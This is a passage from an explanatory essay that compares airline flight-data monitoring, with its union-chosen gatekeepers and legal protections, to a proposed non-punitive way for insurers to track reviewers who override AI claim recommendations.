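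In a typical US programme, the analysts see what the aircraft did but not who flew it. Only a "gatekeeper", usually a pilot whom the pilots' union helps to choose, can connect the flight to its crew. If a plane came in too high, the gatekeeper may phone the pilots to ask why, and might learn that air traffic control had kept them high to avoid another aircraft. Managers see the pattern without the names, and if many crews have the same problem at one airport, the airline can change its procedure or training.

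The pilots have two separate protections. A federal regulation stops the aviation regulator from using data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Protection from the airline itself usually comes from its agreement with the union. An office that copied only the federal regulation would not protect its staff from their manager, the person they worry about most.

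An insurer could similarly send override logs to a small team that includes a gatekeeper elected by the reviewers. The supervisor would learn that the software often misses second operations, but not which reviewer had rejected the most recommendations. With her name off the dashboard, the reviewer in the example could override the refusal without making her own number worse.

Airlines can point to problems that flight data helped them find and fix. This evidence comes mostly from their own records over time, which don't compare similar pilots under punitive and non-punitive monitoring. The programmes also track how crews fly rather than whether they defer to automation. Non-punitive monitoring might be expected to help with deference, but this evidence doesn't show that it does. Some call-centre workers whose employers used AI scores only for coaching felt free to ignore bad suggestions,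 which also suggests a benefit.

The arrangement would be harder to run in an office. Removing names does little to hide a reviewer's identity if one person handles all the dental claims. Pilots also have strong unions and are in danger themselves when they make a mistake, whereas a careless reviewer faces no physical danger. A promise not to punish anyone weakens the accountability that made students check their gauges, because a reviewer who never opens a file would have less to fear.

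Airlines partly address this problem by not protecting deliberate acts. An insurer would need its own exception, such as letting the gatekeeper name a reviewer who keeps missing planted errors after extra training. The insurer would have to publish the rule before collecting any data, so that reviewers didn't have to guess at it as the Allegheny hotline staff did.
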